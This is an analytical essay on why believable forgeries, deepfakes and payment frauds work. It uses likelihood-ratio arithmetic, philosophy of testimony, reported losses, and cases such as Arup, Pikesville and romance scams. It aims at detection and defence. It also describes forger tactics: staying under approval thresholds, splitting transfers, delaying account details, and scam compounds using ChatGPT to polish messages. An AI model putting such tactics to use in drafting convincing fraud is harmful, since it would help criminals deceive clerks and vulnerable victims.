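Researchers who tested UC San Diego Health's staff with fake emails could choose any subject, and when they chose the vacation policy, three in ten recipients clicked. Criminals can choose their subjects too. Judging messages by plausibility works only if the false ones look stranger than the true ones, and a forger who knows what the target normally receives can write a false message that looks ordinary.

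### Two forgeries in a thousand requests

Suppose an accounts office receives 1,000 payment requests a year, two of them forgeries. About 5% of the genuine requests look odd, perhaps because a supplier has changed its letterhead or a manager has written at midnight. If the forgers are careless, 80% of their requests look odd. In an average year, the office will see about 50 odd requests from genuine senders and 1.6 from forgers. An odd request therefore has about a 3% chance of being a forgery, some 15 times the chance for a request picked at random. If the office phones the sender of every odd request, it makes about 52 calls a year and stops four forgeries in five.

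Careful forgers learn what the office's post looks like and copy it, so only 5% of their requests look odd, the same share as among genuine requests. The likelihood ratio falls from 16 to 1, and an odd request now has a 0.2% chance of being a forgery, which is the base rate. The office still makes about 50 calls but stops only one forgery in twenty, the same share it would expect to stop by calling 50 senders at random.

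A forger can even make requests look too ordinary. If only 1% of forgeries look odd, and genuine requests look odd more often than that, an odd request is less likely to be a forgery than a tidy one. A clerk who phones only about the odd ones is then checking the requests least likely to be forged. This could happen in practice, because honest accounts tend to include complications that liars leave out.

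Real offices presumably deal with both kinds of forger. If one of the year's two forgeries is careless and the other careful, an odd request has about a 1.7% chance of being a forgery, so odd requests still deserve some attention. But more than 80% of the forgeries that get through will be careful ones, so a company reviewing its losses will find mostly frauds that sounded normal. It may conclude that its staff's suspicion of odd messages is useless, because it has no record of the frauds that this suspicion stopped. If the staff stopped being suspicious, more careless forgeries would succeed.

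In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, Laplace calculates how much a motive weakens testimony. Once his lottery witness has an interest in announcing number 79, the probability that she is right falls from 90% to at most 10/121, or about 8%. That figure assumes she names 79 in one of every nine errors, instead of one in 999. The motive changes why she might name 79 but not the chance that it is drawn.

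### Coral snakes and king snakes

Don Fallis similarly argues in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020) that deepfakes reduce the amount of information that videos carry. As *Real Fakes* (Harris, 2022) explains, Fallis compares deepfakes to harmless king snakes that have the colouring of venomous coral snakes. The colouring is a good warning where only coral snakes have it, but a poorer one where king snakes also live. How much it reveals depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how often venomous snakes have the colouring compared with harmless ones.

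Fallis had video in mind, but a normal-sounding message is also a signal that a forger can imitate. The forger has an advantage over the snake, which can't study its predators and change its colours.

Not every fake weakens every message. Harris points out that most deepfakes were pornographic, and that they gave nobody much reason to doubt a video of a politician making a speech. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and Political Misinformation in U.S. Elections*, objects to Fallis on similar grounds. He argues that any number of fakes of a minor actor in a Moldovan television drama would not damage the beliefs of someone who has never heard of the actor. Likewise, the clerk should ask how common forgeries are among requests like the one on the desk and ignore how many deepfakes exist.

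Harris thinks that the threat depends on how likely convincing fakes are to appear in a given setting, which depends largely on whether anyone has the means and a motive to make them. A politician saying a platitude is as easy to fake as one saying a slur, but hardly anyone would bother to fake the platitude. A listener who applied this view to the Pikesville clip would have noticed that a racist rant is the sort of thing an enemy would forge.

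By the same reasoning, Harris concludes that content about people and subjects of no broad interest is relatively likely to be authentic, since it is unclear what anyone would gain by faking it. The Arup fraud is a counterexample. Criminals made HK$200 million from a fake meeting in which the finance chief's colleagues had to do little more than look like colleagues. Harris's general view can accommodate this, because he accepts that people should trust recordings of their friends less if those friends include skilled pranksters, and that a used-car lot is a bad place to take anyone's word about cars. His mistake was to judge a forger's motive by how much the content would interest the public. A forger's potential gain depends on what the recipient can do after believing the message, and even a dull message can lead an accounts clerk to make a large payment.

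Sorell came closer to predicting Pikesville. He doubts that deepfakes suit mass politics, because their makers would need to know which voters are undecided, what worries them, when to release the fake and where those voters would see it. Someone with a grudge against an acquaintance already knows whom to send a fake to. Sorell also argues that a fake of private wrongdoing doesn't need to be high quality, because people expect secret recordings to sound bad. His example is the genuine recording that the actress Ambra Battilana Gutierrez made of the film producer Harvey Weinstein with a hidden microphone. Its poor sound made it more convincing. He adds that people already ruin their enemies with cruder tools, which is true, though a rumour about Eiswert would probably not have reached two million people.

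Harris accepts, in the general-audience essay *Why deepfakes pose less of a threat than many predict*, that nothing inside a video guarantees its accuracy. A video's weight as evidence depends on its source and on what the audience already believes. But a careful forger chooses content to fit those beliefs, so the audience can judge only by the source.

### "I would have heard about it by now"

People who hear an unlikely story often also consider whether anyone else has reported it. Sanford Goldberg, a philosopher, named an essay after this reasoning, *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences* gives the example of Victoria, who works in Manhattan and overhears a colleague saying that Canada has declared war on the United States. She rejects the claim, partly because newspapers would have reported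 it.

Goldberg holds that such a belief can amount to knowledge under five conditions. A source must exist that reports on matters of this kind, it must reliably uncover and publish them, and it must have had enough time to do so. The listener must have come across no such report and must be in a position to receive one if it appeared. Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, build on his account to show when absence of evidence is evidence of absence.

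The silence of other sources was strong evidence against the surrender video. Suppose other sources would report 99% of genuine surrenders by a head of state within an hour. After an hour of silence, the odds that the surrender is real fall to a hundredth of what they were, so even a viewer who started with odds of 1 to 10 should now put them at 1 to 1,000. Silence is much weaker evidence at first. If other outlets would report only half of such events in the first five minutes, five minutes of silence only halves the odds. Someone who fakes a public event therefore has little time to be believed, and Zelenskyy's quick denial shortened it further.

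No newspaper covers what a principal says to his deputy behind a closed door. Even if one in a hundred such remarks became public, the lack of a report would divide the odds that this one is real by only about 1.01, which is too little to help. Waiting doesn't help either, because a remark that nobody overheard will still be unreported next month.

At Arup, the real finance chief and the real colleagues could have exposed the story because they knew there was no secret deal. But the employee had no reason to expect to hear from them, since in a genuine confidential transaction everyone else in the company either doesn't know about the deal or has promised not to discuss it. The demand for secrecy therefore made their silence look normal.

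Goldberg's reasoning can also mislead people about real events. *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences* describes Jim, a white worker in Detroit in the 1980s, who hears that police keep stopping Black drivers in a colleague's neighbourhood for no good reason. He decides this can't be true, since he would have read about it. He is wrong because his newspapers don't reliably cover such stops. Many people who believed the Pikesville clip knew from experience that racism often goes unreported, so they were right not to treat Eiswert's clean public record as strong evidence in his favour. But that left them with little evidence against the recording.

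When an event has no other witnesses, a recording may be the only thing that can settle what happened. Rini argues in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* that recordings regulate what people are willing to say, because speakers know a tape might prove them wrong. Sorell thinks they do this only where someone might hold a person's words against them, and that recordings matter mainly in disputes about what happened. Pikesville was such a dispute, and the forgery took the place of the evidence people would normally have used to resolve it.

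Publicity may also explain why people think strange content gives fakes away. Cheng (2026), in an article on legal evidence, lists some famous deepfakes: a robocall in which President Biden seemed to urge New Hampshire voters to skip a primary, a photograph of Pope Francis in a white designer puffer jacket, and the Zelenskyy video. All three depict world-famous men doing unlikely things, which reporters could easily check. The men's fame probably helped expose these fakes at least as much as the odd content did, but someone who learns about fakes from such examples might credit the content.

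### Belief multiplied by consequence

Requests for small sums sound the most normal, but forgers also care about what happens when the target believes them. A simple model of the forger's choice multiplies the chance that the target believes the message and acts on it by what the forger gains if that happens. The invented figures below apply this model to one clerk at a large firm.

| Forged request | Chance the clerk pays | Sum | Expected gain |
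|---|---|---|---|
| Overdue stationery bill | 90% | $500 | $450 |
| Supplier's invoice with new bank details | 40% | $50,000 | $20,000 |
| Confidential deposit for a takeover | 5% | $2 million | $100,000 |
| All the cash the firm has | 1 in 100,000 | $500 million | $5,000 |

The stationery bill is the most believable request but the worst choice for the forger. A larger request is somewhat less likely to be believed but brings in many times more if it is paid. The forger's expected gain rises with the sum until adding another 1% cuts the chance of payment by 1% of its current value. Beyond that point, the chance of payment falls proportionally faster than the sum grows.

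Suppose the chance of payment shrinks by the same proportion with every extra dollar requested, so that it equals e^(−x/s), where x is the sum and s is larger for more trusting offices. The forger's expected gain, x·e^(−x/s), is greatest when x equals s, where the chance of payment is 1/e, or about 37%. Even a forger who had judged the office perfectly would fail nearly two times in three, so a high failure rate doesn't show that forgers are choosing sums badly. The alleged New York group seems to have failed far more often than that, but a group that writes to thousands of companies can still profit.

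The faker's best choice is not always in the middle. If the firm requires a second signature above $50,000, the forger may do best by asking for $49,000. Nearly four in ten viewers accepted an implausible Pelosi video, which might suggest that some people will believe almost anything. If so, belief stops falling at some point as claims get wilder, and a wild claim to a large audience may work best. Some frauds even benefit from being implausible.

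The criminals who defrauded Arup made a fairly bold request. The enormous total and the secrecy were suspicious, but the meeting restored the employee's belief. The criminals also split the money into 15 transfers averaging about HK$13 million, so no single order was for the whole sum. The employee presumably found each transfer easier to accept after making the last.

The Pikesville forger wanted to damage the reputation of Eiswert, a school principal. A fake clip of him grumbling about test scores would have convinced everyone but done no damage. A clip of him planning a massacre, like the one the Carmel pupils made, might have brought the police at once, but people who knew him would have found it absurd. The forger chose a racist rant in private, which was bad enough to end a career but still within what many listeners thought a principal might say.

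The surrender video's makers stood to gain a great deal if Ukrainians believed it, but there was almost no chance of that. This doesn't necessarily mean the makers misjudged it, since they may have wanted only to cause confusion or to reach viewers elsewhere.

How likely people are to believe a fake also depends on where they encounter it. Cavedon-Taylor (2025), in *Deepfakes and Democracy*, argues that deepfakes have had little effect on elections because voters hear so much spin and lying that they discount whatever they are told. He contrasts this with a 2019 fraud in which criminals copied the voice of an energy company's chief executive on the telephone, and an employee who knew him sent $243,000 to a supplier the firm did not normally use. He suggests that a more honest politics might make voters more trusting and so make fakes more worthwhile.

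His reasoning may or may not hold for elections, but it fits an accounts office well. Staff trust requests because 998 of the 1,000 are genuine, and that trust makes it profitable to forge the other two.

### What the forger cannot copy

The careful forger in the payment example matched the office's normal pattern perfectly, which few outsiders could do. An outsider may know what the supplier's invoices look like but not that they always come on the fifth of the month, or that the finance director never uses the word "kindly". Harris similarly notes that a king snake may deceive a novice but not an expert. A forgery might look odd to an outsider 5% of the time but to an experienced clerk 40% of the time. If genuine requests still look odd to the clerk 5% of the time, the likelihood ratio goes back up to 8.

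This advantage depends on the forger being an outsider. At Pikesville, the forger knew the staff by name, and a criminal who has been reading a company's email for a month may know its habits better than a new clerk does.

Details can make a forgery more convincing, but each one is also a chance to make a mistake. If each invented detail has a 10% chance of containing a mistake that an insider would notice, a message with one detail has a 90% chance of passing, and a message with five has only a 59% chance. A forged payment request can be short without seeming evasive. The Pikesville forger needed more detail, including a listener, the vice-principal, who could tell the police that the conversation had never taken place. But a vice-principal who had listened to a real rant without objecting might have said the same.

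A forger can remove almost any oddity from a message, but a forged payment request still has to send the money to an account that the criminal can empty. Suppose that 2% of genuine requests name an account the company has never paid before, and that every forged one does. Among the year's 1,000 requests, about 22 will name a new account, including the two forgeries. Each of those 22 has a 9% chance of being forged, three times the chance for an odd-looking request when forgers were careless, and better wording can't lower it. The office can stop both forgeries by calling to check all 22 requests, however ordinary they sound.

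The equivalent question about the Pikesville clip was who stood to gain from it. The line protecting "DJ" was a clue, but a weaker one than a new bank account, because people who secretly record their boss and release the tape usually have a grievance too. If 80% of forged clips and 50% of genuine ones came from someone with a grudge, a grudge would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.6 in favor of forgery.

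Forgers can also delay the request until the target trusts them. At Arup and in the alleged New York scheme, the account numbers came last, after the target had accepted the requester's identity.

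## Which fabrications do the most damage, the plausible or the implausible?

Police forces and fraud agencies publish figures on what fakes cost, but they sort the cases by type of crime, not by how believable each fake was. Comparing plausible with implausible fabrications therefore means sorting them by hand, for example by treating a payment order from head office as fairly plausible and a prime minister's tip about a miracle investment as implausible. Sorted this way, plausible fakes appear to do more damage in Hong Kong's figures, and implausible ones appear to do more in American figures.

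### Twenty-one clips and two calls

Between November 2023 and May 2024, Hong Kong police learned of 21 deepfake clips of government officials or celebrities online. According to the Hong Kong government, nobody had reported losing money as a direct result of any of them. In the same period, two employees, one of them at Arup, joined private video calls with fake finance chiefs and sent criminals a total of about HK$204 million.

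China Daily (2024) reports that one of the clips copied the voice of John Lee, the head of Hong Kong's government, almost exactly. In it, he seemed to tell television viewers that HK$2,000 would grow to about HK$60,000 within a week. Viewers who noticed nothing wrong with the voice could still have doubted a thirtyfold return in seven days, which may have led them to keep their money.

The contrast is weaker than it looks. Members of the public had reported 19 of the 21 clips, so the count consists mostly of fakes that somebody recognised. Platforms removed all of them at the police's request, perhaps before many people had seen them. Clips like these also rarely cause a loss directly. They lead a viewer to click a link, and the theft happens later, over the phone or in an app, so a victim might blame the caller and never mention the clip to the police.

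Judy Skene, an 86-year-old woman in Ontario, lost her money that way. She told CTV News that in the summer of 2025 she saw a Facebook advertisement in which Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, promised that the Bank of Canada would back a $350 investment. The video was a deepfake, and it was much like the 21 clips in Hong Kong. According to Toronto Life's *An Ontario senior lost $900,000 in a crypto scam*, she assumed that a platform he was promoting must be trustworthy. She paid the $350 and, over the next few months, about $900,000 in all.

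In the Hong Kong government's *LCQ21* of December 2024, officials repeated that police knew of 21 clips and no resulting losses. But they also described a triad-controlled syndicate that used deepfakes in online dating to lure people across Asia into cryptocurrency investments. That case involved more than HK$360 million, more than the two fake finance chiefs obtained together. It is hard to classify as plausible or implausible, because a cryptocurrency tip from a new online partner is stranger than a payment order but much less strange than John Lee's offer.

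Ordinary fakes don't always make much money either. In Hong Kong's first deepfake case, a syndicate used face-swapping software to apply for online loans under other people's names. Loan applications are routine, but the case involved only HK$200,000 over about ten months.

### Mild effects on many people

The harm a false message does depends on how many people see it and how strongly it affects each of them. The best evidence on this comes from research on vaccine news stories, most of which were true. *Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook* (Allen, 2025) summarises a 2024 study in *Science* by Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand. They combined experiments on 18,725 people with crowdsourcing and machine learning to estimate how 13,206 vaccine-related links affected the vaccination intentions of about 233 million American Facebook users. Content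 that encouraged doubts about vaccines but that fact-checkers had not flagged had 46 times the impact of the misinformation they had flagged.

Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* contrasts a false post about tracking microchips in the vaccine with an accurate article about a healthy young person who died after receiving it, a very rare event. MIT Sloan (2024) reports that the unflagged content was less persuasive than the flagged content but that far more people saw it. If a flagged post were, for example, five times as persuasive per view, the unflagged stories would need 230 times as many views to do 46 times the harm.

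A skeptic who judges claims by plausibility would reject the microchip story. He would correctly accept the article about the death, because the death happened. The article would mislead him only if he concluded that such deaths are common.

The study is weaker evidence about fakes, because a forger cannot rely on a newspaper's readership unless the newspaper believes the forgery. It also estimated effects on people's intention to get vaccinated, not on whether they did. Still, it shows that a believable message can do more total harm than an outlandish one that has a larger effect on each viewer.

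Mark Satta, a philosopher at Wayne State University, had expected that the first political deepfake to fool him would be about something important. In Justice Everywhere's *The First Week I Fell for Political Deepfakes Twice*, he describes two images he saw on social media in December 2025. One showed President Trump using a walking frame, and the other showed Vice President JD Vance shouting at a woman who looked like his wife. Satta believed both images and scrolled on. He had read credible reports about Trump's health and rumours about the Vances' marriage, and he thought poorly of Vance.

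The second image bothered him afterwards because it was so grainy that it would have been easy to fake. A quick search showed it was false. He then checked the first, found it was false too, and concluded that he had been on guard for "the wrong thing".

The Vance image did contain something absurd, since a vice president is unlikely to go to an expensive-looking restaurant in a white undershirt. Satta missed it because the rest of the picture fit what he already thought. His experience is good evidence that believable fakes fool people, but weak evidence that they do damage, because he noticed no effect on his behaviour and only suspects that such images add a little to his overall impression of the two men.

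### What Americans reported losing

The largest set of figures comes from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which collects reports from the public. In 2025 it received about a million complaints and, for the first time, tagged those related to AI. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), 22,364 complaints had the tag, with losses of $893 million. The table compares the two most relevant crimes. The averages are losses divided by complaints.

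| Type of crime | Complaints | Losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.65 billion | $118,500 |
| Investment fraud with the AI tag | 4,356 | $632 million | $145,100 |
| All business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 |
| Business email compromise with the AI tag | 135 | $30.3 million | $224,100 |

Investment fraud accounts for 71% of AI-tagged losses, and business email compromise for about 3%. The FBI describes investment clubs that promote their offers with AI-generated videos and voices of celebrities and chief executives. If we count those offers as implausible and a boss's payment order as plausible, the implausible fakes cost Americans about 21 times as much.

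But the tag is a poor measure of how often criminals use AI. It means only that a complaint refers to AI, and a victim who never suspected AI will not have mentioned it. The FBI concludes that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved, based on the gap between $632 million and the total for investment fraud.

The tag probably misses more of the believable fakes. Someone who invested because of a video of Carney will sooner or later learn that Carney never made it. An accounts clerk who paid a forged invoice will learn that it was false, but not whether a person or a chatbot wrote the email. About one in 17 investment complaints has the tag, compared with one in 183 for business email compromise. That difference may reflect how easily victims notice AI as much as how often criminals use it.

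The tag may also pick up cases that involve no fake. A complaint about a website that promised profits from automated AI trading would presumably qualify, even if the website was an ordinary swindle. That error would inflate the figures for investment fraud in particular.

If AI played a part in 21% of the money lost to business email compromise, those AI-related losses would match the $632 million in the investment row, but that figure is presumably too low as well. Nobody has measured AI's share of the losses for either crime. Investment fraud costs 2.8 times as much overall, so fakes in business email compromise would do more damage only if AI's share of the losses there were more than 2.8 times as large.

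### Why an absurd opening can pay

Some criminals seem to make implausible claims on purpose. In the best-known email fraud, a stranger offers a share of a West African fortune to anyone who helps move it abroad, then asks for fees in advance. Most people find these emails comical, and the scammers could easily write something more believable. Herley argues in *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* that the absurdity helps the scammers.

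Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, points out that a scammer can send a million emails for almost nothing, but every reply starts a conversation that takes time. Many people who answer a believable email later become suspicious and never pay. Herley calls them false positives, because the scammer has picked them as victims but gets nothing from them. An absurd email puts them off at the start, so mostly the very gullible reply.

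In this invented example, a scammer writes to a million people, 100 of whom would eventually pay him $2,000 each, and each conversation costs him $50 in labour.

| | Believable email | Absurd email |
|---|---|---|
| Future payers who reply | 90 | 50 |
| Other people who reply | 9,999 | 100 |
| Income | $180,000 | $100,000 |
| Cost of the conversations | $504,450 | $7,500 |
| Profit or loss | −$324,450 | +$92,500 |

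The absurd email loses almost half of the possible victims but makes money, because one reply in three comes from someone who will pay. With the believable email, fewer than one reply in 100 does. Herley also shows that when victims are a tenth as common in the population, the number a scammer finds can fall to a thousandth of what it was.

This model explains why absurdity would be profitable, but it doesn't prove that scammers think this way. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* offers the rival explanation that they copy earlier scammers who succeeded. Both could be true, since scammers who copy whatever works could end up with a good filter without understanding why it works.

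The less believable email's advantage also depends on conversations being expensive. In the example, the believable email earns more if a conversation costs less than about $8. Chatbots could bring the cost far below that, which would give mass fraudsters a reason to sound more normal.

For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders, many of them victims of human trafficking, from compounds in Southeast Asia where criminals force people to run romance scams. These scams open with something ordinary, typically a text that seems to have gone to the wrong number. The workers then ask about the target's job, family and investment experience, and drop people who have little money, reply rarely or keep expressing doubts. They filter their targets much as Herley describes, but through conversation instead of an absurd opening.

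Their invented characters are believable and hard to check. One survivor played a successful woman in the beauty industry, because most men wouldn't ask many questions about that business and would assume she wasn't after their money.

In interviews from late 2024 onwards, all 34 insiders whom researchers asked about AI said their operations used ChatGPT every day, mostly to translate and polish messages. They also said that trafficked labour was still cheaper than full automation. In a separate experiment, 22 volunteers chatted with two partners for a week without knowing that one was a chatbot. On the last day, each partner asked them to install an app, and 46% (about ten people) did so for the chatbot, compared with 18% (about four) for the human. The partners recommended different apps, and the humans had only six hours of training, so the result does not establish that chatbots are better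 than experienced criminals. But it is a reason to doubt that cheaply automated conversations would be unconvincing.

### How a ridiculous story became believable

In January 2025, the French television channel TF1 reported on Anne, a 53-year-old interior designer who had believed she was in a relationship with the actor Brad Pitt. She had lost €830,000, according to Euronews. As a whole, the story was highly implausible. Fortune (2025) reports that people on social media ridiculed the images she had received, including selfies that supposedly showed Pitt in a hospital bed, and that TF1 withdrew the programme after the mockery.

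But Anne heard the story in stages. Global News' *Brad Pitt scammer swindles woman out of $850K in romance scheme* reports that the first contact came from someone claiming to be Pitt's mother, who said her son needed someone like Anne. More than a year of messages followed. According to Rolling Stone UK, Anne at first told herself it was fake and "ridiculous". The scammers later told her that Pitt needed kidney treatment and could not access his money because of his divorce from Angelina Jolie. Fox News adds that the criminals used forged documents as well as AI.

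Bayes' rule shows how someone could get from the first reaction to the payments. Suppose Anne began with odds of one in a million that she was in touch with the real Pitt. She then received nine things, such as a photo, a document or a tender message, and judged each to be five times as likely if he was real. Together they would multiply the odds by almost two million, so she would think he was about twice as likely to be real as not.

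Her arithmetic would be right, but a likelihood ratio of five would be too high. A criminal impersonating Pitt will send photos, documents and tender messages as readily as the real Pitt would. The true ratio for each step is therefore close to 1, and after nine steps the odds are still about one in a million. The Arup employee probably made the same mistake with the faces on the call.

Each claim also made the next more plausible, so the criminals never had to persuade the woman of the whole story at once. A stranger would find a request for hospital money from Brad Pitt absurd, but she already believed she was talking to him. It was plausible to her that he might fall ill, and she could have read about the divorce in any newspaper.

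In investment frauds, the steps are apparent profits and small payouts. In the romance scams that Gressel and colleagues studied, victims first see small gains on a fake trading platform and can often withdraw real money. Skene heard that her $350 had tripled, then invested more and eventually took out a $300,000 mortgage on her flat. A successful withdrawal seems to prove that the platform is legitimate, but a scammer would also allow one to encourage larger deposits.

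Anne's case is hard to classify as plausible or implausible. She said herself that the first message seemed implausible, but by the time she paid, the requests fitted what she believed.

### Damage without belief

Some fabrications do harm even if nobody believes them. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) reports on an experiment that Hameleers and three colleagues ran in 2021 with more than 3,000 people in the United States and the Netherlands. Some participants watched a real political speech and others a fake one. The American fake made Nancy Pelosi seem to sympathise with the rioters who had broken into the Capitol that January. The Dutch one made Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, appear to give a speech against immigrants.

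Participants found the fakes much less believable than the real speeches, but they still thought less of the politicians after watching them. The damage was greatest among people who had liked the politician beforehand. A fact-check right after the video made people believe it even less, but it did not restore the politician's reputation. By the end of the week, most of the damage had faded on its own.

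The averages may hide a minority who believed the fakes, as in the same group's later Pelosi experiment, and their anger could account for part of the drop. But the fact-checks reduced belief without reducing the damage, which suggests belief does not explain all of it. The woman in Pikesville who knew the recording was fake and stayed angry at the principal would fit this pattern.

If this result holds outside the laboratory, an implausible fake still achieves some of what the forger wanted, even with viewers who recognize it as fake. The effect was short-lived, though, and participants saw the clips once or twice as part of a survey. A politician whose enemies released a new fake every few days might not recover between them.

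Loss figures almost completely miss this kind of harm. Late in 2024, more than a hundred people in Hong Kong received extortion emails with crudely altered pornographic images. Nobody paid, so the case adds nothing to total losses. The recipients knew the pictures were fake, and the threat was that other people would see them. In the FBI's figures, the 1,764 AI-tagged extortion complaints outnumber AI-tagged business email compromise complaints by 13 to one but account for only a tenth as much money.

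Euronews reports that, besides losing money, Anne faced a wave of online harassment after the programme, from people who thought the fraud too silly for anyone to believe.

### The fakes that nobody counts

Some skeptics think the danger of deepfakes has been largely overstated. Sorell argues that political deepfakes can do major harm only under particular conditions, which are rare in countries with competing parties and capable news media. Kapoor and Narayanan, two computer scientists, examined 78 election-related deepfakes and concluded that people had exaggerated the threat. They found that cheap fakes, misleading media made without AI, were more common and worked just as well.

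Their argument is a good answer to the fear that AI will decide elections. It applies less well to fraud, where a criminal can gain a lot by deceiving one person and no journalist is watching.

One reader objected that the sample contained only AI content that somebody had identified, and asked about the content that nobody knows is AI-generated. The objection has some force even if the analysis is right about the 78 items in the sample. In the later Pelosi experiment, about 39% of viewers doubted the implausible fakes and 11% doubted the plausible one. If forgers released equal numbers of both kinds, a collection of only the fakes that a viewer had doubted would hold about three and a half implausible fakes for every plausible one. A researcher who relied on that collection would wrongly conclude that forgers preferred strange content.

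How many fakes a count misses depends on what they do. Few thefts as large as Arup's HK$200 million can stay hidden for long, but a forged $500 stationery bill may go into the accounts and stay there. Satta saw no correction of either image in his feed, and he admits he has no good idea how many other deepfakes have fooled him. If the police had never traced the Pikesville email, many people would still believe that clip was a genuine recording of a racist principal.

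People who believe implausible stories go uncounted too. Through Operation Level Up, the FBI contacts people who seem to be losing money to cryptocurrency fraud. According to PPC Land, it notified 3,780 victims in 2025, and 78% of them did not know they were being defrauded. Without that contact, many would have been counted only after losing more money, if at all.

Uncounted fakes are a reason to distrust the totals, but they aren't evidence for either side. Someone who answers every low figure by pointing to undetected fakes can defend any estimate. The missing cases would have to be found by another method, such as having auditors check a random sample of a company's old payments.

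### What the figures can rank

Reported losses rank types of crime fairly well. In 2025 investment fraud cost Americans almost three times as much as business email compromise, and reporting errors would have to be very large and lopsided to reverse that order. The figures also suggest that AI-tagged fraud against companies causes larger losses per complaint than AI-tagged investment fraud. That ranking is shakier because it rests on 135 complaints, and a single theft of $10 million would make up a third of the total losses reported in them.

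They cannot show whether plausible or implausible fakes do more damage, because no agency records how likely the story seemed to the victim. Nor can anyone infer this from the fact that the victim paid, because if every story that persuades someone counts as plausible, plausible fakes do all the damage by definition. A fair comparison would need people similar to the victims, but uninvolved in the cases, to rate both the first message and the final request. They would probably have called both absurd in Anne's case and both normal for a forged invoice. For many romance scams, they might have found the first text ordinary and the last request strange.

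Financial and reputational harm also have no common unit. The Pikesville recording drove Eiswert from his school but took no money from anyone, so a ranking by dollars would put it far below an average forged invoice.

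## What checks work when a message sounds normal, and what does doubting everything cost?

Believable fakes succeed because they look normal. When employers and newspapers warn that AI can now fake anything, they encourage people to doubt normal-looking messages too. Such warnings can lower people's belief in everything without improving their discernment, the ability to tell true messages from false ones.

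In the office with 1,000 payment requests a year, suppose the clerks can't tell the two forgeries from the rest, and a training course raises the share of requests they refuse from 5% to 20%. On average they will refuse 0.3 more forgeries a year and about 150 more genuine requests, or 499 genuine requests from suppliers and colleagues for each extra forgery. The extra doubt would be useful if the clerks phoned the senders instead of refusing the requests, because the calls would show which requests were genuine.

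### Warnings that lower belief in everything

Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Doubt*, tested a warning on 897 Canadian adults in November 2023. Some watched a two-minute video that showed how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney could produce a fake news story about Vladimir Putin's conviction for war crimes. Others watched a similar video about making art with AI, and the rest watched no video. All then saw eight news items, four genuine and four AI-generated, and said whether each event had happened.

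People who had seen the war crimes video called more items fake than people who had seen no video. The odds ratio was 1.16, so someone who would otherwise have called half the items fake would call about 54% fake after the video. The increase did not differ significantly between genuine and invented news. The ability to tell the two apart barely changed, and in both groups it corresponds to about 52 or 53 right answers in 100.

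The effect was small, and a separate index of people's general leaning towards "fake" did not differ significantly between the groups. The video gave no advice on what to look for. Most viewers, when asked about it, said they felt scared and didn't know "what to believe anymore".

Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, found a similar drawback in remedies that offer more help. They showed 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong mock Facebook posts containing fact-checks, tips for reading news critically, or news coverage of misinformation. In the United States and Poland, most of these posts lowered belief in true claims, and many also lowered belief in false ones. The effects in Hong Kong were not significant.

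American fact-checks that named whoever had made a false claim lowered ratings of false claims by about 0.35 points and ratings of true claims by about 0.11. If all claims matter equally, such fact-checks improve people's beliefs overall only when nearly a quarter or more of the claims they meet are false. Hoes and colleagues think the real share is far lower. But claims don't matter equally in a finance office, where believing one forged request can cost more than doubting a hundred genuine ones.

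Fact-checking was also the only approach that improved discernment in the United States. In a follow-up there a week later, all the effects, good and bad, had disappeared. A single warning may therefore do little lasting harm, but neither experiment tested the effect of hearing such warnings every week.

### Who gains when people doubt recordings

General doubt also helps people with something to hide. Eiswert suffered from this liar's dividend because others had already used AI as an excuse. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025) measured how well the excuse works in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched a real embarrassing statement by a politician. Some then read a reply, written by the researchers, in which the politician dismissed the story as misinformation.

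Falsely blaming misinformation helped the politician when participants had read about the scandal in text. In the first experiment, about 44% of people opposed a politician who stayed silent, compared with 32% to 34% when the politician blamed misinformation. In a later experiment, the excuse cut the share who believed the politician had made the remark from 44% to about 35%. Earlier experiments with a vaguer question had found no clear effect on belief, so some people may have become more favorable to the politician without changing their minds about the facts.

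The excuse mostly failed when participants had seen the scandal on video. Only one of four tests found a benefit, and it came from a reply that attacked the politician's opponents. This makes it easier to hold guilty politicians accountable, but it also means that someone shown in a forged video may persuade nobody with a true denial. The experiments were run in 2021 and 2022, before convincing video generators were widely available, and they did not test audio, the format of the Pikesville clip.

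Blaming misinformation did not work significantly better than a plain denial, so part of the liar's dividend may be the benefit liars have always gained from denial. In another experiment, a fact-check could eliminate the dividend. Checking a specific claim can therefore remove an advantage that general suspicion tends to give the guilty.

### Ringing back

The simplest check that doesn't depend on a message's content is the separate-channel check, in which the recipient of a request contacts the supposed sender through a route already known to be genuine, such as a number in the company directory. This works because even a forger who controls every word of the message usually can't answer the real sender's phone.

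In Scientific American's *A deepfake can ruin you before breakfast*, the forensic specialist Hany Farid describes an attack that used a clone of his voice. A lawyer working with him on a sensitive case got a call about it from Farid's number, in Farid's voice. The lawyer later became suspicious and called back, and Farid knew nothing about the earlier call. The attacker had apparently faked the caller ID, but a call to Farid's number still reached Farid.

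The check fails if the contact details come from the message, as the false lawyers' details did in the alleged New York scheme. It can fail if a criminal has taken over the real person's email or phone. It also fails if the real person believes the story, as the chairman of Fideuram did when he ordered his staff to send €95 million abroad.

The chairman, Paolo Molesini, could still have used it himself. Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram sembra uscita da* (2026), which follows an account in Corriere della Sera, explains why the request seemed plausible. Fideuram belongs to the Intesa group, and the fake Intesa chief executive said technical problems kept Intesa from acting directly. The sum, close to €100 million, was normal for such an operation at a bank that manages €450 billion. The lawyer who called to confirm it sounded like a man Molesini knew personally, and emails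 that seemed to come from the lawyer's firm supplied the account details.

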